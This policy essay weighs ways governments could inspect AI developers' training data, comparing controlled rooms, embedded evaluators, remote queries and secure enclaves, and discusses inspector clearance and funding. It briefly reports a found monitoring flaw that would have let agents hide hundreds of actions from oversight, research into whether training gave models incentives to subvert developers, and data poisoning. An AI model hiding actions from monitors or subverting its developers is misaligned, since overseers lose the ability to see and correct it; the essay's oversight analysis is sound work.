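People suing OpenAI have already searched its training data. In 2024, a group of book authors agreed on an inspection protocol with the company. Their lawyers and experts could inspect the data on a secured computer without an internet connection, in a room where phones and cameras were banned. They could take notes but not copy the data into them.

The New York Times and the Daily News, which were also suing OpenAI over copyright, searched OpenAI's data on virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that the company provided. In a letter to the court in November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers wrote that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure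 and file names, so the newspapers had to redo a week's work. Their lawyers had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested.

The Times had sued almost a year before those searches. A government with a standard protocol could avoid much of that delay. It should also keep a backup of its work in the room, on a device the developer can't alter.

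A later exercise at OpenAI used similar physical controls. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks in July and August 2026. OpenAI let them study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises". They still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The exercise concerned monitoring software, not training data, but it suggests that evaluators can do useful work under tight security.

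The restrictions on publication were a bigger drawback. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. A government with legal powers wouldn't have to accept these restrictions.

To search for the 200 protocols, officials could bring their own computer, with no network connection, into the room. The developer would attach read-only drives holding the corpus. The officials would run the search, read the matching documents and try again with paraphrases and translations. Afterwards the developer would take back its drives, and both sides would watch a shredder destroy the computer's own storage. The officials would leave with notes, which someone both sides trust could check for trade secrets. To get a document removed, the government would have to tell the developer about it,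 but could keep the rest of the list secret.

### Staff inside the company

Embedded evaluators work at the developer for weeks or months and use many of its tools. METR's six people at Anthropic have the deepest access any developer has announced. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, they have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

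Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, NDTV reported. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and have much the same publication rights as METR, the only evaluator in the top tier. The top tier also includes employee-like access.

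The published accounts don't establish whether METR can open the training data and code. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said embedded evaluators would be able to observe training and examine how it builds models. Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can presumably see some of the training data and code. But the exclusion of model architecture could keep METR from seeing parts of the code, because training code normally defines the architecture. The exclusion of customer data could also cover any customer conversations used in training. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says only that Anthropic can redact customer data and architecture details from METR's reports, which would be a much smaller restriction.

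In an October proposal quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote that evaluators should ideally have the same access to the codebase as an employee, including access to training code.

OpenAI's terms allow outside assessors access to both training data and code, case by case. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Assessors can receive source code and training data "based on what each evaluation needs", according to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the terms for each group. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to "relevant training data", and will examine whether training gave models an incentive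 to subvert their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints and to records of the model's attempts at tasks and of monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes more limited access. It covers a few models with their raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, but not datasets or training code. The announcement states that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce can ask for more, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Any government evaluator should also publish its requests and the refusals, because readers otherwise can't tell whether it found no problem or never saw the relevant files.

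Conversations with engineers are the main advantage of embedding, and OpenAI restricts them. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who hasn't been pre-approved, according to an NPR story republished by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

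Embedding is a poor way to search for a secret list, because the company's systems probably log searches. It is better for follow-up, such as asking the engineer who built the filter why it missed something. It also exposes the most to the evaluator, since someone who spends four months among a developer's engineers could learn much more about its methods than someone who runs one search.

Companies may not offer governments the same terms as METR. In September 2026, a month before it announced METR's access, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report described in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

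### Remote queries

Remote queries let an evaluator analyze the data without direct access to it. The evaluator writes a program, the developer checks and runs it, and only approved results leave the company. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes software for this. A researcher tests code on made-up data in the same format as the real data, then submits the code to the data's owner.

Anthropic tried a more restricted version in 2026 with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, as Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes. Each team studied about 250,000 of Claude users' conversations, which were not a training corpus. The researchers wrote questions instead of code, and Claude answered each question for every conversation. Claude also grouped similar answers to open-ended questions. Anthropic withheld any group that contained too few conversations or users, and its staff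 read every group's description before release. The entire published output was 2,077 rows, or about 5.6 megabytes.

Researchers at Imperial College London tested the privacy protections by spending two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They failed, but they did recognise a popular open-source project from distinctive wording in one description. Results from a training corpus could identify a licensed archive or a contractor in the same way, so a developer would want to check them for identifying details.

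The same protections would hamper a safety evaluator. A rule that withholds small groups would hide 20 virology protocols or 250 poisoned documents, though it is sensible for studying how people use a chatbot. The researchers also couldn't read conversations to check whether Claude had classified them correctly. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. An outsider who sees only the descriptions could easily miss such a mistake.

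The government's secret list of protocols is a worse problem, because the developer runs the search and can read the search terms. Sending cryptographic hashes of passages from the protocols wouldn't solve this, because the developer could hash every passage in its own corpus and see which ones matched. The government could hide its 200 protocols among 20,000 harmless ones, but a virologist could probably pick out many of the 200.

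Remote queries work better for questions that don't need to be secret, such as how many documents the filter rejected or how often training repeated a source. They require little of the evaluator, but each follow-up question has to wait for another review.

### Secure hardware

The sealed processors described earlier, also called enclaves, can keep both the list and the corpus secret. The two sides first agree on a search program and read its code. The program might return only the identification numbers of matching documents. The developer loads it into an enclave, which creates a pair of keys, one for encryption and one for decryption, and keeps the decryption key inside. The hardware then signs a measurement of the program together with the encryption key.

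The evaluator checks the signature, encrypts the list with that key and sends it. The developer passes the encrypted list, which it can't read, to the enclave and then feeds in the corpus. The program compares the corpus with the list, encrypts the matching numbers for the evaluator and erases the list.

The evaluator still has to read the matches, and asking for 50 documents by number would reveal part of the list. To avoid this, the evaluator could request 5,000 random documents along with the 50, or read the matches in a controlled room.

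An official could also misuse a list that the developer can't see, for example by adding sentences from a licensed archive to find out whether the developer had bought the archive. To reduce this risk, the program could limit the number of entries and matches, and a cleared person from outside the evaluator's organisation could check the list beforehand.

As with attested training, the evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever controls the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted keys from the secure parts of recent Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, so a neutral site would be safer than the developer's own data centre. An enclave also doesn't verify that the developer supplied the real corpus, so the evaluator would still need hashes recorded at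 the time of training.

The table compares the four arrangements. The costs are rough judgements, because nobody has published a comparison for training data.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can do | What could leak | Main cost | Can the protocol list stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled room | Search, read documents and change the search | What evaluators remember or write down | Travel, supervision and slow work | Mostly, on the evaluator's own computer |
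| Embedded staff | Use internal tools and question engineers | The developer's methods, plans and unreleased work | Skilled staff for months | Not if the company's systems log searches |
| Remote queries | Get counts and other approved results | Unusual sources that the results make recognisable | The developer's time for each review | No |
| Secure hardware | Run one agreed search | Whatever the program returns, and more if someone tampers with the machine | Months of engineering, then little per search | Yes, if the hardware is sound |

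### Inspectors and who pays them

A controlled room can stop an evaluator from taking a file, but not from remembering six mixture weights. Officials' existing confidentiality duties help with this, as do ordinary precautions. METR, for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by animal codenames. Only the people who work on an evaluation can see the model's outputs, and new employees practise answering awkward questions about secrets. METR still had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed its computers for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

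A government that uses a secret list needs officials with security clearances. These can take months to obtain and can exclude many foreign researchers. The government could let a few cleared officials handle the list while uncleared experts examine the filters and code. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar division for developers' secrets, in which only part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

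The number of inspectors matters too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs is quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independant researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* as saying that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is surely right about a whole company, but six people could check one virology filter.

AI agents can help inspectors with the reading, but inspectors would need time to check the agents' work. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack delegated much of its analysis to AI agents, and Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that their outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

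Developers can also influence who inspects them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but a company could use them to keep out a critic. A government should let the developer object to an inspector, but make the final decision itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. In the United States, senior bank examiners must already wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they examined. After a year, much of what an AI inspector remembered about a data mixture would also be out of date.

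Payment creates another conflict. Anthropic is paying Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but few evaluators could raise that much.

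AI inspections could be funded the way US bank supervision is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges banks fees and uses the money to employ examiners, so a bank pays for its inspection without choosing the inspector. Apollo's pilot amounts to two years of one person's work. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, including overheads, an inspection of that size would cost about $1 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

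### Starting with post-training data

A government that can't inspect everything should probably start with post-training data. One of the open fine-tuning datasets mentioned earlier has about 0.65 billion tokens. Ten people reading at normal speed for eight hours a day could finish it in a year and a half, while Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take them nearly 15,000 years. In practice they would use software to select what to read, but they could check what it selected far more thoroughly in the smaller dataset.

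Post-training data also more directly affects whether a model refuses dangerous requests or learns to cheat, and random samples of it are more likely to contain poisoned examples. The OpenAI pilots already tend to focus on post-training, with METR studying reinforcement learning and Transluce reviewing tests of post-trained models.

Sharing post-training data is risky even when the dataset is small. The data can include users' conversations and expensive examples written by experts, which a rival could copy far more easily than a web crawl. Reinforcement learning can produce so many transcripts that evaluators would have to sample them. A controlled room suits this material because evaluators need to read it closely and the developer has good reason to keep it on site.

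Evaluators who started there would miss most of the 200 pathogen protocols, which are more likely to be in scientific papers and web pages used for pretraining. To find them, the government could first inspect the pretraining filter and its reject rates, then search the full corpus in a room or an enclave.
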